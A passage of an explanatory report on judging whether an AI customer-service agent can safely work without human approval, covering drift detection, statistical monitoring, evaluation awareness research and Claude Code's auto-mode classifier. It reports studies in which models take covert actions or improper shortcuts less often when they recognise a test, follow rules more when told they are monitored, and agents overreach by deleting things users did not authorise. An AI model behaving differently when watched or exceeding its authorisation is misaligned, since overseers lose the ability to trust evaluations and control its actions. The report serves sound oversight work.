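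## Drift: when behaviour changes after the evidence was gathered

The retailer's 3,000 clean refunds support an upper bound of 1 failure in 1,000 only for the system that issued them. The fourth premise is that this system has not changed since then.

### What can change

| What changes | Example | Signal that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model or servers | A new release runs under the old name | Different results on a fixed set of test requests |
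| Instructions or permissions | A manager extends the returns period from 30 to 60 days | A different configuration hash |
| A tool or data source | The order database starts to return prices without tax | Different answers to the same daily test queries |
| The mix of requests | Christmas returns bring more refunds above $90 | A change in the number of requests of each kind |
| The agent's memory | The agent saves a note that complaints about couriers are usually genuine | Different results on test requests with and without the saved notes |
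| The judge that scores the agent | An update makes the judge more lenient | Different verdicts on refunds that people have already labelled |

Any of these could double the number of flagged refunds, so the retailer needs the separate signals to find the cause. If the hash, the test requests and the judge's verdicts on labelled refunds are all unchanged, the cause is more likely to be the customers, the live data or the agent's memory.

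### Changes on the provider's side

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number was prime, with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow an instruction to reason step by step and answered "composite" almost every time, which was right for about half of the numbers.

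The study's first version tested only primes, and many readers took the fall in accuracy as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay written in reply, argued that this reading confused behaviour with capability. A model may be able to do something and still not do it when given a particular prompt, and providers regularly adjust behaviour through extra training. In the essay's own test on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". By the essay's account, neither version could really test whether a number was prime.

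The revised study's balanced set casts some doubt on that, since the March version still did much better on it. But its composite numbers were easier than those in the essay, which had excluded any with a factor below 30. About 95% of composite numbers in that range have such a factor.

The distinction affects how the retailer repairs the agent more than it affects the agent's record. An agent that stops checking delivery dates will pay wrong refunds, even if it could check them with a different prompt. New instructions might fix the problem, but they would be another change to the system.

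OpenAI gave the 2023 versions separate names, so a developer could choose between them. When a developer uses a general model name, the provider chooses the version. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional ideas. They found that behaviour under one general name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", reversed completely within two months. The earlier figures came from a previous run of the benchmark they had adapted, so differences in procedure may explain part of the reversal. The retailer can reduce the risk of such a change by requesting a dated release, for as long as the provider keeps it available.

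Even a model release identified by date can behave differently if the provider's servers change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from August 5. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made a model drop its most probable next word.

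Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first fault was also hard to detect because it was small. When it affected 0.8% of requests, about four questions in a 500-question test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers were wrong, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Some users fared much worse than this average suggests, because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. A retailer that looks only at its overall error rate could likewise overlook a few customers for whom the agent fails repeatedly.

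Quality can also fall when only the software around the model changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding products. One, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to keep messages short, after weeks of testing had found no problem. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

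The third change affected what the agent remembered. The software was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Although this agent lost information instead of accumulating it, the case shows that a change in memory can alter behaviour when the model stays the same.

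### Hashing the configuration

Configuration hashing detects edits to the agent's own settings. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that does this. An operator first approves a definition of the agent, which includes its instructions, model, tools and permissions. The software writes these fields in a standard format and computes a SHA-256 hash of the result. Later, it hashes the current definition the same way. If the hashes differ, it lists the changed fields and prompts the operator to review them. The hash excludes counters and timestamps, so ordinary use doesn't change it.

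This method catches even a one-word edit to a listed field, but it can't detect changes outside the list. Quadri names three kinds of drift it misses: a provider changing how the model behaves, a tool returning different data, and a change in the documents that the agent searches. Quadri's list also has no separate field for the amount of reasoning, so a change like Anthropic's on March 4 could leave the hash the same. The retailer should add the reasoning setting to its own list, along with the full text of the returns policy if the agent reads it from a separate document.

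KYA also compares the oversight that an agent's configuration requires with the oversight that happens in each run. An agent might be configured for partial human oversight but run 90% of the time without any. In the retailer's case, this comparison could reveal that a software fault was letting refunds skip the approval step.

### Re-running a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of requests that the operator reruns after each change, and at regular intervals in case the provider has changed something without notice. The retailer could choose 400 old refund requests with known correct outcomes. It also has to save the order data from that time, or a new delivery date could change the result.

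*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or referring the case to a person. These differences show which requests to inspect, though the new outcome may be better. The measure misses changes within the same type of outcome. If the agent used to pay $80 and now pays $95, the outcome is still a payment, so the retailer has to compare the amounts too.

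Some differences will appear even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends measuring these differences first with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Suppose two runs of the retailer's unchanged agent differ on 12 of the 400 requests, and after an update 40 outcomes differ from the previous version's, with 30 going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the update had made the agent neither better nor worse overall, a split at least this unfavourable would occur about 0.1% of the time.

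Kaplan also shows how a reference set can give false reassurance. He trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of the models normally reasons before it answers, and with reasoning on, it was indistinguishable in behaviour from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. In an earlier run across seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

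Kaplan had changed these small models on purpose, so the effect of a commercial update may differ in size. But the retailer should run its reference set with the same reasoning setting as the live agent, and again if it reduces that setting to save money. It should also score refunds and deletions separately.

A fixed set of test requests becomes less useful over time, as customers' requests change and engineers adjust the agent to pass the tests. *RADE* therefore recommends also testing each update on a fresh set of requests.

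### Detecting a rise from 2% to 4%

Suppose employees review 100 of the 250 refunds each day and normally find a minor error, such as a forgotten delivery fee, in 2% of them. The error rate then doubles to 4%.

The simplest check is to compare a period before the change with one after it. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of reviewed refunds needed in each period is

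(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. At 100 reviews a day, each period lasts over 11 days. The retailer also needs to know when the change happened in order to choose the periods.

A control chart works without that date. It plots each day's errors against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal average. Here the average is 2 errors a day with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the limit is 6.2 and a day with 7 or more errors raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 250 days. But after the error rate doubles to 4%, the chart takes nine days on average to raise an alarm, because each point uses only one day's errors.

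CUSUM (cumulative sum) combines evidence from several days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring language models with this family of methods, which goes back to work by Page in 1954. Each day, the retailer adds that day's errors to a running sum and subtracts 3, halfway between the old average of 2 and the 4 it wants to detect. If the sum falls below zero, the retailer resets it to zero. An alarm goes off when the sum reaches 6.

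| Day | Errors in 100 refunds | Calculation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 3 | 6: alarm |

No day in this example reaches 7 errors, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. With these settings, CUSUM detects the doubling after about six days on average and raises a false alarm about once in 460 days. It is therefore faster than the control chart here and raises fewer false alarms, though a sudden jump to 10 errors would trigger either method on the first day.

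Engineers can also apply CUSUM within a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does this with monitors fitted only to healthy runs, so an operator doesn't have to collect failures first.

These methods are all slow to detect rare failures. If wrong deletions rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, detecting the increase by comparing two periods would take about 23,500 deletions in each, or 470 days. So for deletions, the retailer has to rely much more on the hash and the reference set, which can reveal a change before any customer loses an account.

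### Looking at the data every day

The calculation of 1,140 refunds assumes that the retailer checks the result once, at the end, but a manager with a dashboard is likely to check it every morning. Each check is another chance for random variation to cross the limit. With ten evenly spaced checks of accumulating data, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance grows with further checks.

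A sequential test sets its limit so that people can check the results as often as they like. For the refund agent, the test could start with a score of 1, double it for each wrong refund, and multiply it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, for each correct one. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 4% error rate divided by its probability at a 2% error rate. If the true rate is still 2%, the score stays the same on average, since 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98 = 1.

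The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so an alarm set at a score of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often anyone checks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule for monitoring a single run in progress, with the alarm set at 1 divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate.

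If the error rate doubles on the day this test starts, the test takes about 400 reviewed refunds, or four days, to raise the alarm. But if the agent has 30 good days first, the score falls so low that the alarm comes about 28 days after the change. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its sum go below zero. The tradeoff is that it has no lifetime limit on false alarms and will eventually raise one.

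*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how checking results repeatedly affects a test for changes in a model judge. The method repeatedly gives the judge a set of anchor cases, whose answers stay fixed, so any change in its verdicts on them must come from the judge. On two datasets with no drift, a common test that compares recent results with a baseline raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of trials. A sequential test raised them in about 3% of trials.

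The sequential test also caught a subtle shift towards leniency in 97% of trials on one dataset and 83% on the other. A classical change detector with a properly calibrated limit caught it in only 8% and 40%. Such a shift would be dangerous for the retailer because a more lenient judge makes the agent's record look better.

Sequential methods can estimate an error rate as well as raise an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes confidence sequences, which are ranges for an estimate that remain valid however often someone checks them and whenever they decide to stop. They would let the retailer check each morning whether its error rate was low enough, without the repeated checks making it overconfident.

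### How much of the old record survives a change

Once the retailer knows that something has changed, it has to decide how far its 3,000 clean refunds still count as evidence. The most cautious choice is to disregard them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) takes a similar position on new model versions, requiring the operator to suspend the agent immediately, discard the baseline of normal behaviour and reinstate the agent only after a new validation.

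Restarting the count means only 12 more days of approvals for refunds, but 60 for deletions. If the system changes every 30 days, the retailer will never collect more than 1,500 clean deletions under one version, which support a bound of only 1 in 500. The retailer might also delay a useful security update to avoid restarting the count.

The retailer could instead carry over some of the evidence after a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that operators write down rules for acceptable behaviour and automatically block any model update that breaks them. Such a test can stop a bad update, but it may miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 300 practice deletions without a mistake support a bound of 1 in 100 on the error rate, which is too weak to carry over a bound of 1 in 1,000.

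A stronger test is to replay all 3,000 old requests through the new version, with the deletion tool disconnected. When it proposes the same action as the old version, the retailer already knows whether that action was correct. If 3% of the proposals differ, employees have 90 cases to review, which takes 15 hours at ten minutes each. A replay with no wrong deletions proposed would support the original bound of 1 in 1,000 for the new version, as long as the old requests resemble future ones and nobody used them to tune that version.

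But a replay fails when the new version asks the customer a different question, because the record doesn't contain the answer. The retailer may also have erased some conversations for privacy reasons. Counting each old case as half a case would allow for doubt about whether old cases resemble new ones, but one half would be an arbitrary choice. Even modest doubt of this kind can cancel the benefit of a record, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the second city.

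The third approach is to decide in advance which changes count as minor. Quadri mentions a precedent in the US rules for medical devices, under which a manufacturer can agree on a range of changes with the regulator beforehand. The retailer's list might look like this:

| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| The order database moves to a faster server and returns identical data | The record stands |
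| An engineer edits one line of the instructions | The record stands if a full replay finds no new errors |
| The provider releases a new model | Both counts restart, and deletions also need a clean replay |
| The agent gets a new tool or a wider permission | The count restarts for every action class that could use it |

A list like this stops the people who want to keep the record from deciding after an update that the update was minor. They could still misjudge a change when they write the list. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short looked harmless and passed weeks of tests. The list should therefore require a test even for small edits to the instructions. It can't cover changes the provider doesn't announce, so the retailer has to keep running the reference set and CUSUM between updates.

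After its problems in 2026, Anthropic said it would introduce riskier changes gradually. The retailer could do the same by running the old and new versions side by side on randomly chosen customers. Both versions would receive the same mix of requests, so a difference in their error rates could not be due to the season. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires 1,140 reviewed refunds from each version, which would take 23 days if employees split their 100 daily reviews evenly between the two. Restarting the refund count takes only 12 days, but it would expose more customers to a bad update in the meantime.

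## Whether behaviour under supervision predicts behaviour without it

Removing the approval step changes the conditions the agent works under, even if the agent stays the same. The fifth premise is that the agent would behave just as well without that step.

### The agent and the employee share one record

The retailer's 3,000 refunds without harm are a record of the agent and the employee together. Two very different pairs could produce it:

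| | Good agent, idle approver | Poor agent, careful approver |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the agent proposed | 3,000 | 3,060 |
| Proposals the employee refused | 0 | 60 |
| Proposals the employee corrected | 0 | 90 |
| Refunds paid | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 0 | 0 |

The payment ledger is the same for both agents. The good agent would have done as well without the employee, even if the employee had been approving everything unread. The poor agent got 150 of its 3,060 proposals wrong, about 1 in 20, and would make about 12 wrong payments a day without the employee.

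A ledger with no wrong payments is weaker evidence that the agent is accurate when the employee checking its proposals is more careful. The rate of wrong payments is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of wrong proposals the employee misses. If a ledger of 3,000 refunds contains no wrong payments, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at about 1 in 1,000. The agent's own error rate could then be as high as 1 in 200 if the employee misses one wrong proposal in five, or 1 in 50 if the employee misses only one in twenty.

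The retailer can avoid this problem by counting every justified refusal or correction as a failure of the agent. Corrections are easier to lose from the records than refusals, because if the employee changes $90 to $80 in the payment form, the ledger shows only $80. The software therefore has to store both amounts.

The employee may also be improving the agent's proposals. An agent that sees a refusal can adjust its next proposal for the same customer, and an agent with a memory may save the correction for later. This feedback stops when the approval step is removed, so the error rate among past proposals could understate the error rate afterwards.

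### Different tasks and different customers

People may give an agent different work when it is supervised than when it works alone. Suppose staff handle the ten hardest refund requests each day themselves, and start sending them to the agent once it works alone. If the agent already handles 250 ordinary requests a day, and gets 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 20 hard ones wrong, its wrong refunds triple, from one every four days to three every four days. Errors can also fall when supervision ends, if staff were sending the agent doubtful cases only because they knew a colleague would check the result.

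Attackers may try more often once a check is removed. Suppose a false story about a stolen parcel convinces the agent but never the employee who approves refunds. While the employee is there, few people try the story because it earns them nothing. Once the approval step is gone, each successful attempt earns up to $100, and people who succeed may tell others. Even the first unsupervised week might contain few attempts, because news of the trick takes time to spread.

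### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They look for it in the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guesswork. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but they may not act on it.

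Developers' reports from 2026 suggest that models are recognising evaluations more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures for Anthropic's models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that internal signs of recognition were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

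Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the methods differ. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to Transformer, a publication on AI. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

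Making tests more realistic helps only for a while. OpenAI explains in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that a setting that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Newer models are quicker to notice synthetic data or tool results that contradict each other. Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

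### Whether recognition changes conduct

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that extra training had reduced the share of test runs in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often referred to being in a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising the test made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. A March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog also lists o3 among the models whose awareness of a test had influenced the results.

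A simple experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an improper shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

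Another experiment is closer to the retailer's problem because it varied supervision directly. Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas, with a rule that favoured one of two answers. In one condition they indicated that answers might be monitored, and in another that they would not be. On average, each model followed the rule more often when monitoring was indicated, by between about 5 and 50 percentage points, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The models included GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3, which are now old, and choosing between two written answers is very different from paying a refund.

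The opposing view is that a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would outside one. Anthropic took roughly this position on Claude Opus 4.8, judging that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects".

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It compares how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test measured whether an agent respected the warnings it came across. All six models did worse in the test than in production, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs but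 only 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases, so if they simply behaved better whenever they recognised a test, they should have done better in the test than in production.

The model's view of the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it took the aim to be resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it mistook the warning itself for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen then told models simply that this was an evaluation, the success rate did not change significantly, but it rose substantially when they named the right aim and fell substantially when they named the wrong one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in one open model, Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a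 test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries.

The lack of effect from the plain statement is not conclusive. In most test runs, the models already mentioned a test without being told about it, so the statement gave them new information in only a minority of runs. Hsu and Arnesen also matched the test and production cases only approximately. Their result is compatible with peralice's, because the line in peralice's experiment stated the aim of the test as well as announcing it. Recognising a test probably changes behaviour in some models and tasks, in a direction that is hard to predict.

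This research is indirect evidence for the retailer, because most of it compares behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use. Refunds under approval are already ordinary use, with real customers and orders, so the agent has fewer reasons to suspect a test. It may still find signs of supervision in its instructions or tool descriptions, such as a tool called "submit refund for approval". The retailer can remove these signs by giving the agent the same text whether or not an employee will check its proposal.

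### Removing approval at random

The retailer can measure the effect of removing approval by doing so for a small random share of cases. Random assignment avoids the matching problem that Hsu and Arnesen faced. A trial for refunds could work as follows:

1. Before a conversation starts, software gives each new customer a 10% chance of joining the group without approval, and keeps that assignment for later conversations.
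2. The agent pays this group's refunds immediately, which comes to about 25 a day. An employee approves or refuses the rest as before.
3. Reviewers later judge all 25 proposals, along with 75 random ones from the approved group, without knowing which group each came from.
4. The retailer compares the share of wrong proposals in the two groups, including proposals that the employee refused or corrected.

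Each customer's assignment has to stay fixed because a customer could otherwise try again after a refusal. If every conversation were assigned anew, someone who started ten would have a 65% chance of avoiding the employee at least once. Refunds per customer must also be limited, since a dishonest customer who receives money instantly may come back for more.

The software makes the draw at the start so that the trial captures every effect of removing approval, including any change in the agent's behaviour. If it made the draw after the agent's proposal, the proposal could not depend on the result, and the trial would measure only how many mistakes the employee catches.

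Suppose that 1% of proposals are wrong under approval, and that the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, at a 5% significance level. The number of refunds needed in the group without approval is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 3) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 1,800.

The calculation divides by 3 because the approved group's sample is three times as large. At 25 refunds a day, the trial takes 72 days.

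If the agent's error rate stays at 1%, it will make about 18 wrong payments in this group. The employee would have stopped about 14 of them, so the trial costs at most about $1,440 in extra losses. If the rate doubles, there will be about 36 wrong payments, worth at most $3,600. In the worst case, every payment in the group is wrong, and the retailer loses $2,500 a day until it notices. The maximum loss would be $35,000 if that took two weeks, or about $5,000 if reviewers checked every payment within two days. The retailer should decide before the trial what loss would end it.

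Even if none of the trial's 1,800 refunds caused a serious failure, such as a leak of customer data, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would still be 1 in 600. The trial also understates how attackers would respond once approval ends for everyone. An attempt would then be worth up to $100, compared with at most $10 on average during the trial, when a false story that an employee would catch succeeds for only about one new customer in ten.

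Comparing the groups would not reveal a general rise in fraud, because fraudsters with new accounts don't know which group they will be in and would try the story in both. To detect such a rise, the retailer has to track the total number of wrong proposals over time, for example with CUSUM, and continue after the trial ends.

### Delaying deletions

The same trial would be unacceptable for deletions. With a 10% share, five deletions a day would go ahead without approval, so reaching 1,800 would take 360 days. If 1% were wrong, about 18 customers would lose their accounts, and ending the trial early would not restore any accounts already deleted. Most of the harm would fall on customers who never agreed to take part, whereas the retailer risks its own money with refunds.

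The retailer can gather some evidence without deleting anything. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, replays production conversations with a new model, which takes them for tests about as often as models do in production. The retailer could replay old deletion requests with the tool disconnected, once with instructions that mention approval and once without. If the agent proposes more wrong deletions when approval isn't mentioned, the retailer has found a problem at no risk to customers. But neither a replay nor shadow mode, in which the agent only proposes actions, can show how customers would respond. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* adds that a model may take a test for real use and still act differently after deployment, because the test did not resemble the setting in which it was deployed.

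A better option is to delay the deletion. When the agent decides to delete an account, the software closes it immediately but keeps the data for seven days. It sends the customer a notice with a link to cancel the deletion, and erases the data only if nobody objects. At 50 deletions a day, about 350 accounts would be waiting at any time. If the retailer has a legal deadline for erasing personal data, the delay has to fit within that deadline.

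The delay is not necessarily enough to replace the employee. If 1% of proposed deletions are wrong, the agent proposes a wrong one every two days. An employee who catches four out of five lets one through every ten days. If the retailer relied on the notices alone, and 70% of the affected customers responded in time, one would get through about every seven days. With both checks, and if their misses were unrelated, one would get through about every 33 days. The misses would be related if an impostor had taken over the customer's email account, because the impostor could request the deletion and then ignore the notice. Sending a second notice by text message would help.

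The delay before data is erased also makes a randomised trial possible. The agent could handle half of the deletion requests, chosen at random, without prior approval, while an employee still checks every closed account during the delay. With 25 requests a day in each group, the retailer could detect a rise in wrong proposals from 1% to 2% after about 2,300 requests per group, or 93 days. Even if the error rate stayed at 1%, about 23 customers would be locked out by mistake, so the checks should happen within hours rather than at the end of the week. The trial would save no labour while it runs, because the employee would still review all 50 deletions a day.

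Delay works only if the harm comes at the end of the waiting period. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the harm is immediate, so the retailer would have to hold the message itself until someone had checked it.

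## Human approval as a control, and a case of its replacement

The sixth premise is that the remaining risk is acceptable, given what the control costs and prevents. The decision depends on how many wrong refunds the retailer's employee catches. The retailer has so far assumed four out of five, but nobody has measured it.

If 1 proposal in 100 is wrong, as before, that catch rate saves at most $200 a day. The 250 daily refund approvals cost $125 if each takes one minute and the employee earns $30 an hour, so they may be worth it. But an employee who catches only 14% of wrong refunds stops about one every three days, which saves at most $35 a day. The retailer would then lose little by removing the approval step, but it would already have been paying most of the agent's wrong refunds.

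The approval rate can't show which kind of employee the retailer has. Someone who approves 99% of proposals may have refused all the wrong ones and no others, or may have refused good ones and approved the wrong ones. To find out, the retailer can plant wrong proposals in the employee's queue, much as it tests its monitor. It should add only a few at a time, because an employee who keeps seeing wrong proposals will start to look for them. At two a day, 50 test proposals take 25 days, and a measured catch rate of 80% would still be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 66% to 90%. The retailer should also count the good proposals that the employee refuses.

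### Why people stop checking

Approval fatigue is a loss of attention from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Automation complacency is a tendency to check an automated system too little because it usually works. An employee can suffer from both. After 3,000 correct proposals, the employee can reasonably expect the next one to be correct too, so a better agent may get less careful supervision.

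*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the empirical research and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review found a similar pattern in automation bias, which is relying too much on an imperfect decision aid. For example, an employee might overlook a duplicate refund because the software showed no warning, or approve a bad one because the agent recommended it. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

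The retailer therefore can't rely on a reminder to read carefully or a second approver to fix a weak approval step. Giving the employee fewer other tasks during approvals would address the cause more directly. The review gives no figure for how many wrong refunds an inattentive employee would miss, so the retailer still has to measure that.

### What experienced users do

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

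Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could be better oversight, because they focus their attention on the moments that need it.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so has less need to interrupt. Once that user turns approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if the user catches fewer mistakes overall. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of them, people gave missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

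Some of the change may have causes other than skill or neglect. The study's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have adjusted the settings to their taste as they got to know the product. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. To choose between skill and neglect as the main explanation, Anthropic would need to know what share of harmful actions each group of users caught, which counts of approvals and interruptions do not measure.

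### From a prompt for every action to a classifier

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. By March 2026 users were accepting 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who tired of the requests could run the agent in an isolated environment, which took work to set up, or turn off all the checks.

That month Anthropic offered a third option, called auto mode, in which software decides whether an action may go ahead. It sorts actions into three tiers:

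| Tier | Actions | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own settings allow | None |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | None, because developers can review and undo edits with version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

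Auto mode suspends any user rule it identifies as broad enough to allow almost any command, because such a rule would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower reasoning only on the few it blocks.

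Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It removed the tool results because they may contain text that an attacker wrote. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

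When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user to take over. A false alarm therefore usually causes one extra attempt instead of ending the session.

Anthropic published these error rates at the launch:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
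|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also let through a larger number of dangerous actions. An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user might ask it to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code on their own computer, and the agent might also delete the team's shared copies. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

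The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and the true miss rate could be higher.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who reviewed every action carefully. To decide whether to make it the default, the company needed to know how carefully most people reviewed actions.

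### The default changes in August

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported the change that day in *PSA*, on the technology site 9to5Mac. Users who had chosen another setting kept it, and large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to turn auto mode on themselves.

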